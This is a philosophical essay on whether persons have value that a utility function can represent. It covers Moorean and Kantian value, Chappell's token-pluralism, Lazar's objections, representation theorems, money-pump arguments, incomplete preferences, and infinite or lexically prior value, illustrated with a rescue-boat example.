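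Anderson's example of a dying man also counts against the translation. If a man we love is gravely ill, the best way to express that love may be to wish him a quick and merciful death. We then want him to stop existing even though he is still valuable.

We could weaken the translation to "it would be bad if Ana died while her life could still be good for her". This gives no reason to create anyone, and it fits the case of the dying man. But it covers only part of what people owe Ana. Lying to her could be disrespectful even if it shortened no one's life and made no one unhappy. A Moorean can add her being deceived to the list of bad states, and keep adding states until the list matches everything respect requires. Even if such a list is possible, we can still ask why these states belong on it. The natural answer is that they are all ways of wronging or failing Ana. This explains the badness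 of the states by her value, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen thought.

### Bradley's two concepts

Bradley thinks that Mooreans and Kantians have often talked past each other because they use "intrinsic value" for two different concepts. Mooreans want to know how good lives and worlds are, while Kantians want to know how we must treat people and perhaps other things. A concept that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for the other.

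Part of his evidence is that the disagreement is suspiciously basic. Mooreans usually think that intrinsic value comes in degrees, whereas many Kantians deny it. If someone said that mass didn't come in degrees, so that everything with mass had the same mass, we would suspect she didn't have the concept of mass. Mooreans also say that some states, such as someone's being in pain, have negative value. Kantians say that a thing has or lacks the value they are interested in, but never that it has a negative amount.

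Bradley also argues that each side needs the other's concept. Kant held that in the best possible world everyone is happy and deserves to be. A world of good but miserable people could therefore be better, and the value of their good wills can't explain why. Ranking worlds by that value alone might lead us to conclude that we should bring as many good wills into the world as possible, which Bradley calls a strange and un-Kantian view. Moorean value, in turn, can't explain the respect that Kantians think persons are owed, since we may be glad that someone is enjoying herself but we don't respect her enjoyment.

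Some philosophers use both concepts. The environmental ethicist Paul Taylor says that a living thing has "inherent worth" if its good deserves the concern of all moral agents and the realisation of its good has intrinsic value. He thus attributes worth to the organism and intrinsic value to a state of affairs. If his definition is coherent, the two kinds of value are compatible.

Bradley's proposal persuasively explains many of these disputes. It shows how someone can say that Ana has value and deny that her mere existence makes the world better. But it doesn't settle what to do if producing the best outcome would require treating someone in a way that is inconsistent with her value. Bradley expects Mooreans and Kantians to go on disagreeing about which concept is more fundamental and which is more useful in a theory of right action.

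Tucker doubts that the Kantian concept is a concept of value. He thinks it is closer to moral standing or obligation, because it has no degrees. A Kantian could accept this without giving up much, since by "value" she mainly meant being owed respect. But then a utility function can't measure value in her sense, because it doesn't come in amounts.

A person's standing might still affect a utility function indirectly. Bradley suggests that the states with Moorean value might be those in which someone has Kantian value and a certain level of welfare. We could write the value of such a state as

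v = s × n,

where n is the individual's level of welfare and s is 1 if she has Kantian value and 0 if she doesn't. Jane's happy years then have positive value and her unhappy years have negative value, while nothing that happens to a weed has any. This captures the idea that Jane's welfare matters because she does. But s is 1 for everyone on the rocks, so it makes no difference to any comparison between them. All the differences come from their welfare, and many critics of utilitarianism have thought that this is what goes wrong.

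### People as containers

Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, objected that utilitarians treat individuals as mere receptacles for valuable experiences, like cups valued only for the tea in them. He thought that a genius, a child with a learning disability, Mother Teresa and an unscrupulous used-car salesman all have the same "inherent value", which is distinct from the value of their experiences.

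Wilson (2006), in *Respect of Utilitarianism*, replies that pleasures are states of individuals, so anyone who values a pleasure values the individual who has it. But someone can value a state of a thing without valuing the thing for its own sake, as a camper on a cold night may value the warmth of a stone. If valuing a person's pleasure does involve valuing the person, it must be because of what pleasure is to the person who feels it.

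Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, gives a better reply by separating two reasons a utilitarian might have for relieving pain. Suppose Bob is in agony. A "utility fundamentalist" wants there to be less pain in the world, and Bob happens to be where some of it occurs. A welfarist wants to relieve Bob's pain because it is bad for Bob. If the welfarist came to believe that some pain was good for Bob in itself, she would no longer want to remove it for its own sake, but the utility fundamentalist would still want to. Chappell thinks Regan's complaint is fair against the utility fundamentalist and that utilitarians should be welfarists.

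Chappell (2023), in *The Mere Means Objection*, adds that a utilitarian who sacrifices one person to save five still regards that person as important, because she would give up other goods, even some of her own, to spare him. Chappell says nobody would do that for something they regarded as a mere means. But people often go to great trouble to protect a useful tool. The utilitarian differs because she would also make sacrifices for someone who was of no use to anyone else. This shows that she doesn't treat people merely as means to others' good, though they might still matter to her only as places where welfare can occur.

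### Replacing one person with another

Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, describes a version of the view on which it doesn't matter if a receptacle breaks, as long as its contents can go into another without spilling. Suppose the rest of Ana's life would contain 40 units of happiness. A scientist could kill her painlessly and create a new person whose life would contain 41. If total happiness is all that matters and there are no side effects, the scientist would improve the world by one unit. Most people think this would be a terrible thing to do.

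Chappell replies that utilitarians can improve their theory of what is bad by counting a further harm of death. Besides preventing future happiness, death cuts short the victim's plans and projects. If the harm to Ana's projects is 10 units, replacing her changes the total by 41 − 40 − 10, or −9, so the scientist should not replace her.

This gives the right answer here, but only by raising the number of units a newcomer's life must contain to justify replacing Ana. At 60 units, the total again favours killing her. The reply also gives most protection to people with many plans. A newborn has none, and Maria von Herbert at her worst may have had very few, yet replacing either with someone happier seems as wrong as replacing Ana. Chappell's refinement explains why death can be worse than failing to create an equally happy person, but it doesn't give a person a value that no newcomer could match.

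### Connie's indifference

Chappell thinks the strongest form of the container objection concerns what utilitarians care about. He imagines Connie, a consequentialist with two poison victims to treat and enough antivenom for one. Saving either would produce the same total welfare. Connie looks at their pleading faces and feels completely indifferent, as if she were choosing between a 20-dollar bill and two tens.

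Connie is right to think that the two victims count equally, since preferring one without reason would be unfair to the other. But according to Chappell, she is wrong to treat them as fungible. People are normally indifferent between things that serve the same goal equally well. A thirsty man doesn't mind if someone swaps his glass of water for another just like it, because he only wants to quench his thirst. Connie wants only a high total of welfare, and she treats each victim as just a way of getting it.

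The two victims' welfare is part of the total, not a cause of it in the way that medicine causes a recovery. Chappell calls such parts "constitutive means". Some pleasures are like this. If a massage of either foot would be equally pleasant, it makes sense to be indifferent about which foot to have massaged, because one wants the pleasure and not the pleasure of that foot in particular. But if one can save only a great painting or an equally great sculpture from a fire, saving either means losing something that the other can't replace.

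Chappell therefore distinguishes two forms of utilitarianism. On the token-monistic form, total welfare is the only thing good for its own sake. On the token-pluralistic form, each person's welfare is a separate good, and a good utilitarian desires each one separately. Suppose there are only two people, with welfare levels w₁ and w₂. Both forms rank outcomes by w₁ + w₂, but Connie has one desire, for the sum, while a token-pluralist has two equally strong desires, one for each person's welfare.

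The token-pluralist would be torn in Connie's place. She has strong reasons to save each victim, and whichever she chooses, she will regret the other's death for that person's sake. She can also think that a large benefit to one person outweighs a smaller harm to someone else without cancelling that harm. Someone who spends five dollars to earn ten has nothing to regret, because all he wanted was more money. But if a five-unit harm to Ben brings Carla a ten-unit benefit, the harm to Ben is still regrettable, even if the trade was right.

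Chappell thinks a utilitarian can respect both victims while holding that their lives have precisely comparable value. Someone could let a tiny consideration break the tie and still feel the full force of both claims. If the two lives were exactly equal in value, offering a dollar to whoever saves the first victim would settle whom to save, but it doesn't seem to. Utilitarians can allow for this, he says, by treating the lives as only roughly equal.

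It is harder to explain how a token-pluralist can care separately about people she has never heard of, since she can't have a desire about Harry in particular if she doesn't know he exists. Chappell says a token-pluralist's general concern for strangers can stand in for the separate desires she would have if she knew them. This seems right, since a doctor who funds a distant clinic doesn't treat its patients as interchangeable merely because she can't name them.

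The reply doesn't extend to people who may never exist, because the general desire then has no particular person to stand in for. Chappell suggests that we can still distinguish a world in which only Bill has a happy child from one in which only Max does, and feel torn between them. But it isn't clear that we would feel torn if the choice didn't affect Bill or Max. Most of us would be indifferent to the sex of the hundredth child born in the year 2500. Chappell concedes that possible people may be fungible, but says that every moral theory would then have to accept this. Even if possible people are fungible, there is still an important difference between Ana and a possible newcomer, which counts against replacing her when the totals are equal.

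### Lazar's objections

Lazar, in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, doubts that anyone could value total welfare for its own sake and each person's welfare only as a means, because the total is just everyone's welfare taken together. Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, answers that this overlooks a real difference in what people want. Chappell seems right, since a shopkeeper may care about the day's takings without caring separately about any sale, even though the takings consist entirely of sales.

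Lazar's more serious objection is that token-pluralism changes what a utilitarian feels but not what she does. He thinks the separateness of persons concerns how we ought to act. Chappell (2018) replies in *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons* that critics can't assume this. They have to begin with what it is to value separate people properly, and then show that valuing them this way requires limits on what we may do to them.

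Lazar argues that attitudes are irrelevant, using the example of a manager who must cull some kangaroos so that the rest don't starve. She would be callous if she felt no ambivalence. Yet Lazar thinks it acceptable to treat kangaroos as mere sites for value, and concludes that ambivalence can't be what distinguishes treating someone as more than a site. Chappell replies that if each kangaroo's death remains regrettable, the kangaroos aren't mere sites.

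Lazar also points out that costs and benefits within one life don't always cancel. When he gets up in the night to house-train his Labrador, the later benefit justifies the lost sleep but doesn't erase it. Chappell is less sure. He thinks that if he had a headache today, expected a similar one tomorrow and had only one pill, he should be indifferent about when to take it. But he accepts that someone who becomes a human rights lawyer instead of an artist may reasonably regret the creative life she gave up, even if she chose well.

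These examples suggest that Chappell and Lazar are answering different complaints. If we can rightly be torn about kangaroos, paintings and careers, being torn isn't what distinguishes our relations with people. But Regan's complaint covered animals too, since he thought utilitarians also treated them as receptacles. Token-pluralism is a good answer to Regan, but it doesn't answer a critic who thinks that Ana's value limits what others may do to her or demand of her.

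Lazar defends a view of this kind, on which a being with moral status matters unconditionally, not only to the extent that her welfare is at stake. Otherwise she would be like "a cell in a spreadsheet" that matters only for what it adds to the column. Lazar argues that if Ana always had to give up X units of welfare so that Ben could gain X + 1, her interests would determine what she must do and she herself would count for nothing. He concludes that she may refuse. She may also make a sacrifice that lowers total welfare, such as giving Ben the last of the water when she needs it more. Even ordering a takeaway meal that she will enjoy less is at worst irrational, not wrong.

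A utilitarian can't grant these permissions, even if she desires each person's good separately. Lazar's argument therefore offers the connection Chappell demands between valuing people and limits on what morality requires. But it is less clear that the connection holds, because a utilitarian could agree that Ana matters in her own right and still ask why that lets Ana keep X units when Ben, who matters just as much, could have X + 1. Lazar says that claims about moral status are too basic to derive from anything deeper. He defends his account by how well it explains the permissions most people believe in, so someone who doubts those permissions will have little reason to accept it.

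### What a total leaves out

Suppose that the boat should go to Ben and Carla because two people gain more than one person does. If we list the gains to Ana, Ben and Carla in that order, the choice is between (g, 0, 0) and (0, g, g). The totals are g and 2g, so saving Ben and Carla is better by g. Saving Ben would also be better by g if he were the only one stranded and the alternative were to leave him there, but in that case nobody else would be left to drown.

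A total can also hide whether anyone could have been better off. Suppose we can either help Jane, who already exists, or provide a greater benefit in the future. If the benefit would go to Jim, who will exist in any case, then helping Jane leaves him worse off than he could have been. If the benefit would instead consist in a happier person being born in Jim's place, then Jim has no complaint if we help Jane, because the alternative would have done nothing for him. The totals can be the same in both cases. The philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks the difference between the cases affects whom we should help. Chappell agrees that the difference matters, but thinks a utilitarian can recognise it by regretting Jim's loss in the first case.

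The total also doesn't show whether people matter for their own sake or for their usefulness. Carla is the only doctor on the coast, so she might save several patients if the boat saved her. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that choosing someone for such a reason treats those left behind merely as means, because it counts their lesser usefulness against them. Chappell replies with a choice between giving medicine to two dying children and putting it in a machine that will make enough for three others. Using the machine doesn't treat anyone as a mere means, and it is hard to see why it would be worse if the way to save the three also saved a pharmacist. His reply is convincing about the choice, but someone who saw only that "save Carla" had the highest number might wrongly conclude that Carla was worth more than Ana.

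None of this shows that the total ranks the outcomes wrongly, or that a utility function has to ignore who gains and who loses. The function's inputs are whole outcomes, and "Ana drowns while Ben and Carla live" specifies who drowns. We lose that information only when we replace the outcome with its number. Connie's mistake was to care only about the number. A rescuer can use the numbers to decide where to steer and still regret Ana's death for Ana's sake.

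## When a ranking can be written as a utility function

The rescuer can give outcomes numbers that match her ranking only if the ranking meets certain conditions. For instance, she must be able to compare any two outcomes, and she can't prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The conditions are stricter if she also has to use the numbers to choose when she doesn't know how a trip will turn out.

### Putting outcomes in order

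A ranking is complete if, of any two options, one always ranks at least as high as the other. It is transitive if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, x also ranks at least as high as z. These two conditions are enough for a utility function if the options are countable, meaning that one could list them as first, second, third and so on without leaving any out. To find such a function, give the nth option on the list, xₙ, a weight of 1/2ⁿ. The utility of an option is then the total weight of everything ranked below it:

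u(x) = the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which xₙ ranks below x.

If x ranks above y, then everything below y is also below x, and so is y itself, so x gets the higher number.

Suppose we list "everyone drowns", "Ana survives" and "Ben and Carla survive" in that order, which is also the rescuer's ranking from worst to best. Their utilities are 0, 1/2 and 3/4. If we list them in the opposite order, their utilities, again from worst to best, are 0, 1/8 and 3/8. Both sets represent the ranking, because only the order of the numbers matters.

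Some sets of options are too large to list. For example, no list contains every length of time between 20 and 21 years that Ana might live. The economist Gerard Debreu proved theorems in the 1950s that cover such cases. A complete and transitive ranking of a larger set has a utility function exactly when the set has a countable selection of options such that, whenever x ranks above y, some option in the selection ranks no higher than x and no lower than y. If longer lives always rank higher, the lives whose length in years is a ratio of whole numbers form such a selection, because one of these lengths lies between any two different lengths. Rankings with lexical priority can fail this condition. Broome mentions one that compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off, and so on, and has no numerical representation.

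### Adding risk

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s what a ranking of gambles requires. Let X, Y and Z be gambles, which may include certain outcomes, and let pX + (1 − p)Z be the gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The four axioms, which Elliott Thornley sets out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), come to this:

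- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.
- **Independence:** if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p between 0 and 1.

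An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. If a gamble X has possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

Independence means that if the rescuer prefers going to Ben and Carla over going to Ana, she must still prefer it when both trips have the same added chance of engine failure. Continuity means that if she would rather save Ana than nobody, and would rather save Ben and Carla than Ana, then there is some chance of saving Ben and Carla, short of certainty, for which she would give up a certain rescue of Ana. Anyone who gives one good lexical priority over another rejects continuity.

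Here is how to find a utility from a gamble. Suppose the boat is certain to reach Ana, but a current makes the other trip risky, and if that trip fails all three will drown. We may choose any two numbers for the worst and best outcomes, so let "everyone drowns" be 0 and "Ben and Carla survive" be 20. We then ask the rescuer how likely the risky trip would have to be to succeed for her to be indifferent between the trips. If she answers 50%, the utility of Ana's survival must be

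0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10.

The number now applies to other choices. If the weather changes so that the boat has a 90% chance of reaching Ana and a 60% chance of reaching Ben and Carla, the expected utilities are 9 and 12, so she should go to Ben and Carla.

### What the numbers leave open

If we add 10 to every utility, the three outcomes get 10, 20 and 30. The two trips in bad weather then have expected utilities of 19 and 22, so the rescuer chooses as before. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number wouldn't change her choices either. In general, if u represents her preferences in this way, so does any function v with

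v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a is positive,

and no other function does. On the first scale, the survival of Ben and Carla has twice the utility of Ana's survival (20 against 10), and on the second it has one and a half times as much (30 against 20). So "twice as valuable" has no meaning here. Comparisons between differences do have a meaning. On both scales, the step from nobody's survival to Ana's is as large as the step from Ana's to Ben and Carla's.

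The rescuer's preferences don't establish that value is absent when everyone drowns, and she could surely think of a worse outcome. We can still set zero at that outcome and legitimately compare differences from it. "Twice as valuable" would then mean that saving two people is twice as great an improvement on everyone drowning as saving one.

Even the differences may not measure how good the outcomes are, as the example of the hours of philosophy showed. Suppose a second rescuer is indifferent between saving Ana and an 80% chance of reaching Ben and Carla. On the same scale, her utility for Ana's survival is 16. She might think that saving a second person adds little, or she might think that saving two people is exactly twice as good as saving one but hate to risk saving nobody. Her utility function is the same in either case, so we can't tell from it what she thinks a second life is worth.

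To rule out the second explanation, we would have to assume what Broome calls Bernoulli's Hypothesis, that a gamble is exactly as good as the average of the goods it might bring. Daniel Bernoulli seems to have assumed this in 1738, and according to Broome it stayed at the foundation of expected utility theory for two centuries.

Broome also gives the best case for the hypothesis. We need some account of what it means for one amount of wellbeing to be greater than another, and it might mean that the greater amount counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. Suppose that, for Ana, x is better than y and y is better than z, but y for certain is better than an even chance of x or z. Then the possible loss from y to z counts for more than the possible gain from y to x. Since u(y) > ½u(x) + ½u(z), it follows that

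u(y) − u(z) > u(x) − u(y).

So the differences in utility match the weights. Broome thinks this argument is weak by itself, since the gamble might be worse simply because risk is bad for Ana. He thinks Harsanyi's theorem about combining different people's good makes it much stronger. But even if the argument works, it gives us a measure of how good Ana's possible lives are for her, not of her own worth.

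### Hibbard's claim about ethical systems

Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that any ethical system can be expressed by a utility function if it gives a complete and transitive ranking of possible human histories. This includes systems of rules. For example, the utility of a history could depend on how many rules the agent breaks in it and how serious they are.

The claim is correct for the histories he describes. Each is a finite series of actions and observations drawn from finite sets, so there are countably many and the method of weights works. If histories could be infinite, there would be uncountably many, and the ranking would also have to meet the condition for larger sets.

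But the result commits us to very little. If Dina's owner ranks histories by how much land his family owns in them, his ranking has a utility function too. Hibbard presents his proposal as utilitarian ethics, but a function that counts broken promises doesn't have to add up people's welfare. He also says the values belong to whole histories and we don't have to divide them among the people who live in those histories. That helps him answer critics who object to putting a price on a life, but it also means the function doesn't assign a value to any person.

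The ranking also doesn't determine which choice to make under risk. Hibbard says completeness and transitivity are enough if we are content to derive preferences over gambles from preferences over outcomes by taking expected utilities. But many utility functions fit the same ranking of outcomes, and using different ones can lead to opposite choices between gambles.

Hibbard's own example shows this. A robot police officer sees a hitman aiming at a victim. Each man may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, so there are nine outcomes, which Hibbard scores from 0 (both dead) to 1 (both unhurt). The victim's condition matters more than the hitman's. With his probabilities, shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and not shooting 0.36, so the robot shoots. Suppose we keep the ranking, the probabilities and the best outcome's score of 1, but score the other eight outcomes, from worst to best, 0, 0.01,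 0.02 and so on up to 0.07. Shooting then has an expected value of about 0.07 and not shooting about 0.12, so the robot doesn't shoot. An ethical system that only ranks histories doesn't determine which scores are right.

Some ethical systems also don't provide the ranking that Hibbard needs. Lazar thinks Ana may keep a good for herself even if Ben would gain slightly more from it. Suppose she may keep the last of the water whether it would bring Ben 11 units of welfare or 12. If "she may do either" meant that the two options rank equally, keeping the water would be equal to giving Ben 11 units and also to giving him 12. By transitivity, giving him 11 would be as good as giving him 12, which is false. Lazar could instead accept a complete ranking and say that Ana may sometimes choose less than the best, but then the utility function would leave out that part of his ethics.

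### Why a ranking of lives should be transitive

A ranking of rescue plans can easily become circular. Suppose a relief coordinator expects plan A to save 1,000 people, plan B 1,020 and plan C 1,040, but the quality of care is best under A and worst under C. She thinks a difference of 20 is within the margin of error, so she decides those comparisons by quality of care. When the difference is 40, she chooses the plan that she expects to save more people. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

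The usual argument that such preferences are irrational is that they turn her into a "money pump". If she starts with plan A, she will trade it for C, then C for B, and then give up a crate of medicine to trade B for A. She is back where she started with one crate fewer. But if she knows about all three offers in advance, she will trade A for C and stop, because she prefers C to having A with less medicine.

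Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a version that works even if the coordinator looks ahead. She has plan A and knows she will get up to three offers, each only if she refuses the one before. The first is to keep A and hand over a crate of medicine, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. Assume she prefers A to B even if keeping A leaves her with one crate fewer.

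1. If she reached the third offer, she would accept it, since she prefers C to A.
2. So refusing the second offer would leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept the second offer.
3. So refusing the first offer would leave her with B. She prefers A with one crate fewer to B, so she accepts the first offer.
4. She has now paid for plan A, which she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.
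5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for nothing. She reasoned correctly at every step, so the fault must lie in her preferences.

Nobody is likely to make her these offers, but Gustafsson argues that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on her luck in avoiding such situations. In a ranking of lives, the loss would also be serious, because patients would go without the medicine.

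The coordinator could object that "plan A with one crate fewer" doesn't fully describe what she gets. Perhaps she would rather have B than have A with one crate fewer when she could have kept the crate. Gustafsson replies that if we may always redescribe outcomes like this, no pattern of choices will count as irrational. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

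This creates a difficulty for Hibbard, because if outcomes are whole histories, each one includes the offers the agent refused, and she never faces quite the same outcome twice. Hibbard notices a similar effect with independence. Two different actions can't lead to the same history, so his agents never have to compare two gambles that share an outcome. Adding detail to the outcomes makes the axioms easier to satisfy, so they rule out less.

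A circular ranking is even harder to defend on Moore's view than on one that starts from preferences. Moore thought that a thing's nature determines how much value it has, and amounts can't be ordered in a circle. So a follower of Moore would struggle to dismiss the pump as being only about choosers, by claiming that C really is better than A, A than B, and B than C, even though people who know this can lose medicine.

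The classic argument doesn't fully establish transitivity. It covers only circles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Someone who can't taste one extra lump of sugar in her coffee may be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. Her preferences aren't transitive but don't form such a circle. Gustafsson has extended the argument to cases like hers, but his 2022 version assumes that her preferences are complete.

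### Whether it must also be complete

Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted complete preferences only "for the moment", as quoted in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018). The economist Robert Aumann later called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom. The common defence, according to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), is that "people, in the end, make choices". Hibbard similarly argues that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no way to decide between two actions.

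But the rescuer can pick a rock without ranking the people on it. Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg. Rescue cases seem to be of the second kind, since a dollar didn't settle which of Connie's two poison victims to save. So completeness is most doubtful when we compare one person's life with another's.

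Completeness doesn't require anyone to have ranked every pair of lives in advance. Gustafsson compares preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but can work out any sum we enter. The comparison answers the objection that nobody could think about so many options, but it is less help with the finding, reported in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, that people's preferences change systematically with how the options are presented. People's dispositions may therefore not yield a single ranking, although this doesn't show that a rational person's wouldn't.

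A simple money pump against gaps starts with the rescuer on course for Ana. She can switch to Ben, and then back to Ana if she throws her coat overboard. She has a gap between Ana's survival and Ben's, and losing the coat is too trivial to make her prefer saving Ben. So she can switch twice without going against any preference, and lose her coat for nothing. But she doesn't have to switch back, and Gustafsson agrees that this isn't a convincing way to exploit anyone.

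He therefore constructs a pump that does force her. It relies on a principle of caution, which says that a person shouldn't refuse an offer if refusing could leave them with something worse and couldn't lead to anything they prefer. The rescuer knows that she will rescue Ana and lose nothing unless she accepts one of up to four offers. As before, she gets each offer only if she refuses the one before it. The offers, in order, are to rescue Ana and lose the coat, to rescue Ana and lose both the coat and the boots, to rescue Ben and lose nothing, and to rescue Ben and lose the coat.

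1. At the fourth offer, she has a gap between Ben without the coat and Ana at no cost, so she might choose either.
2. So if she refused the third offer, she might end up saving Ben without her coat, which is worse than saving him at no cost. Refusing couldn't lead to anything she prefers to that, so she would accept.
3. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between Ana without the coat and boots and Ben at no cost. She has a gap here too, so she might choose either.
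4. So if she refused the first offer, she might end up without her boots as well as her coat, and refusing couldn't lead to anything she prefers to that offer. She accepts, and loses her coat when she could have saved Ana at no cost.

Thornley replies that she can avoid every such pump by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she refuses to save Ana and lose her coat, she won't later agree to save Ana and lose her coat and boots. If she refuses to save Ben and lose nothing, she won't save him and lose her coat. She can then safely refuse all four offers. Thornley argues that the policy never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers.

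Gustafsson thinks only the options still open to her should matter, so an offer she has refused is a sunk cost. But when she prefers neither of two options, she has to choose somehow, and it is hard to see why she may toss a coin but not consider what she has already refused. The same policy wouldn't help the relief coordinator. Having refused A with one crate fewer, she couldn't accept B, and having refused B, she couldn't accept C. She would have to keep A although she prefers C. The pump against circular preferences is therefore much stronger than the pump against gaps. The pump against gaps also relies on more assumptions, ten in Gustafsson's own list compared with six for circles.

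Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley mainly disputes the claim that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms because they would otherwise lose things they value. If such systems can follow the policy, the risk of those losses doesn't show that their preferences will be complete.

If the rescuer's preferences have gaps, no single utility function represents them. The usual alternative is to use a set of functions, where the rescuer prefers one gamble to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. Suppose Ana's doctor uses one function for length of life and another for freedom from pain. The standard treatment scores 1 on each. A new treatment has an even chance of scoring 4 and 0 or 0 and 4, so it averages 2 on each. On this approach, the doctor prefers the new treatment, although she wouldn't prefer either of its possible results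 to the result of the standard treatment.

That violates Negative Dominance, the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance is incompatible with the independence axiom. The paper recommends looking for a theory without independence. So someone who denies that we can always rank one person's life against another's may have to give up two of the four axioms.

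## How a value without price could be modelled

Many people think that no sum of money could be worth as much as a person. Kant expressed this by contrasting price with dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but a thing with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Walden (2023), in *Great Beyond All Comparison*, illustrates the contrast with a mock action film in which villains plan to shoot cobras into an elementary school to rob its cafeteria. The hero is outraged that they would kill children "for three hundred measly bucks". The small sum makes the villains look worse, but holding out for a thousand dollars a head would still have misvalued the children, because the mistake was to set a price at all.

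A utility function that covers both lives and money seems to set one too, since we can apparently ask how much money has the same utility as a life. Whether this is really so depends on how we model dignity. Three choices help to test the possible models:

- **One or two:** the boat can reach Ana, or Ben and Carla.
- **Certainty or chance:** a sound boat is certain to reach Ana, and a leaky one has a 1 percent chance.
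- **A life or money:** the rescuer can save Ana, or a box of banknotes that is floating out to sea.

Most people would save two, take the sound boat, and save Ana however much money was in the box. But they don't think the town should spend its whole budget to make the harbour very slightly safer, so a good model also has to allow for small risks.

### Infinite value

Perhaps people are above every price because their value is infinite. Walden argues for this as follows:

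1. A person is worth at least as much as any possible thing.
2. For any finite amount, there could be a thing worth more.
3. So a person's value is not finite.

Walden uses "things" to mean items that have value only because of their relation to people. He supports the first premise with the principle that nothing is worth more than what gives it value. A muffin that is valuable only for pleasure and nutrition can't be worth more than they are. As for the second premise, a cure for one disease would be more valuable if it also cured another, or if there were a dozen doses. Human needs might limit such improvements, but there could always be more humans. If seeing a certain painting is worth t to each viewer, then n viewings are worth nt, which exceeds any finite amount when n is large enough.

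The painting example doesn't show that any one person has infinite value, because the value of the viewings depends on all n viewers. It shows at most that the viewers together are worth nt or more. Walden avoids this problem in another example. Veronica, the only person in her world, values tea a quarter more each time she asks herself whether it is really valuable. If she asks faster and faster, her tea will pass any finite value before a minute is up. But Walden measures the value of her tea by how many crackers she would trade for it, and we can't tell from a rising exchange rate whether tea has become more valuable or crackers less.

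Even if the argument worked, infinite value would give the wrong answer to two of the three choices. Saving Ben and Carla would be no better than saving Ana, because ∞ + ∞ = ∞, and the leaky boat would be as good as the sound one, because 0.01 × ∞ = ∞. The model ranks saving Ana above any box of money, but it ranks the slightest chance of saving her just as high. Nearly everything the rescuer might do has some tiny chance of saving somebody, so rowing to the rocks would be no better than going home.

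The mathematician Georg Cantor showed that some infinite numbers are larger than others. Giving each person the smallest of them, ℵ₀, would let us compare Ana and Ben, who would be equal in value in a precise sense. Two people would still count for no more than one, though, because ℵ₀ + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀.

Walden doesn't think ℵ₀ is enough in any case. He imagines George, who admires mathematical sets and values larger ones more. If George's attitudes can give sets their value, then for every infinite number there could be a thing worth more. A person would have to be worth at least as much as each of these things, so no number could be a person's value. Walden compares this to the reason there is no set of all sets, which would have to be both smaller than the collection of its subsets and at least as large as that collection. He concludes that a person's value is too great to compare with anything.

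This is closer to what Kant said, but the argument began by comparing people with things. Walden could reply that the comparison shows what goes wrong if we put them on one scale, but then we would need another explanation of how Ana ranks above the box of money. Walden suggests that the right response to a person's value is to experience her as sublime, as one might experience a vast mountain landscape, and he doesn't expect a rule to capture this. The conclusion also doesn't help steer the boat, since the rescuer could be in awe of all three people and still not know which way to go.

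### Lexical priority

Adding to an infinite value or taking a fraction of it changes nothing. We can avoid this problem by counting lives and money separately. Let (n, m) be an outcome in which the rescuer saves n lives and m dollars. If lives have lexical priority, (n, m) ranks above (n′, m′) when n is greater than n′, or when n equals n′ and m is greater than m′. So (2, 0) is better than (1, 0), and (1, 0) is better than (0, m) however large m is.

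Whether a utility function can represent such a ranking depends on whether the good that comes first varies continuously. Suppose that it is the length of Ana's life, which could be any number of years between 20 and 21, and that money matters only when two lengths are the same. Even if the only sums involved are no dollars and one dollar, no utility function represents the ranking:

1. Suppose there were such a function, u. For each length x, u(x, 1) would be greater than u(x, 0), because the extra dollar makes the outcome better.
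2. Between any two different numbers there is a fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers. So for each x we can choose a fraction q(x) between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1).
3. If y is longer than x, then u(y, 0) is greater than u(x, 1), because the longer life is better even without the dollar. So q(y) is greater than q(x).
4. So every length has a fraction of its own.
5. But we can put all the fractions in a list, while no list contains every length between 20 and 21. There aren't enough fractions, so u can't exist.

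There is no such difficulty with whole lives. Since nobody can save one and a half people, we can define

u(n, m) = n + m/(1 + m).

The money term grows as m grows but never reaches 1. A million dollars has a utility just under 1, and saving Ana with no money has a utility of exactly 1. Every other comparison also follows lexical priority. So a utility function can rank a person above every price, provided that nothing is uncertain. Noggle (2000), in *On the Cross of Mere Utility*, mentions the similar possibility that we could rank people against amounts of utility without being able to say how much more they are worth.

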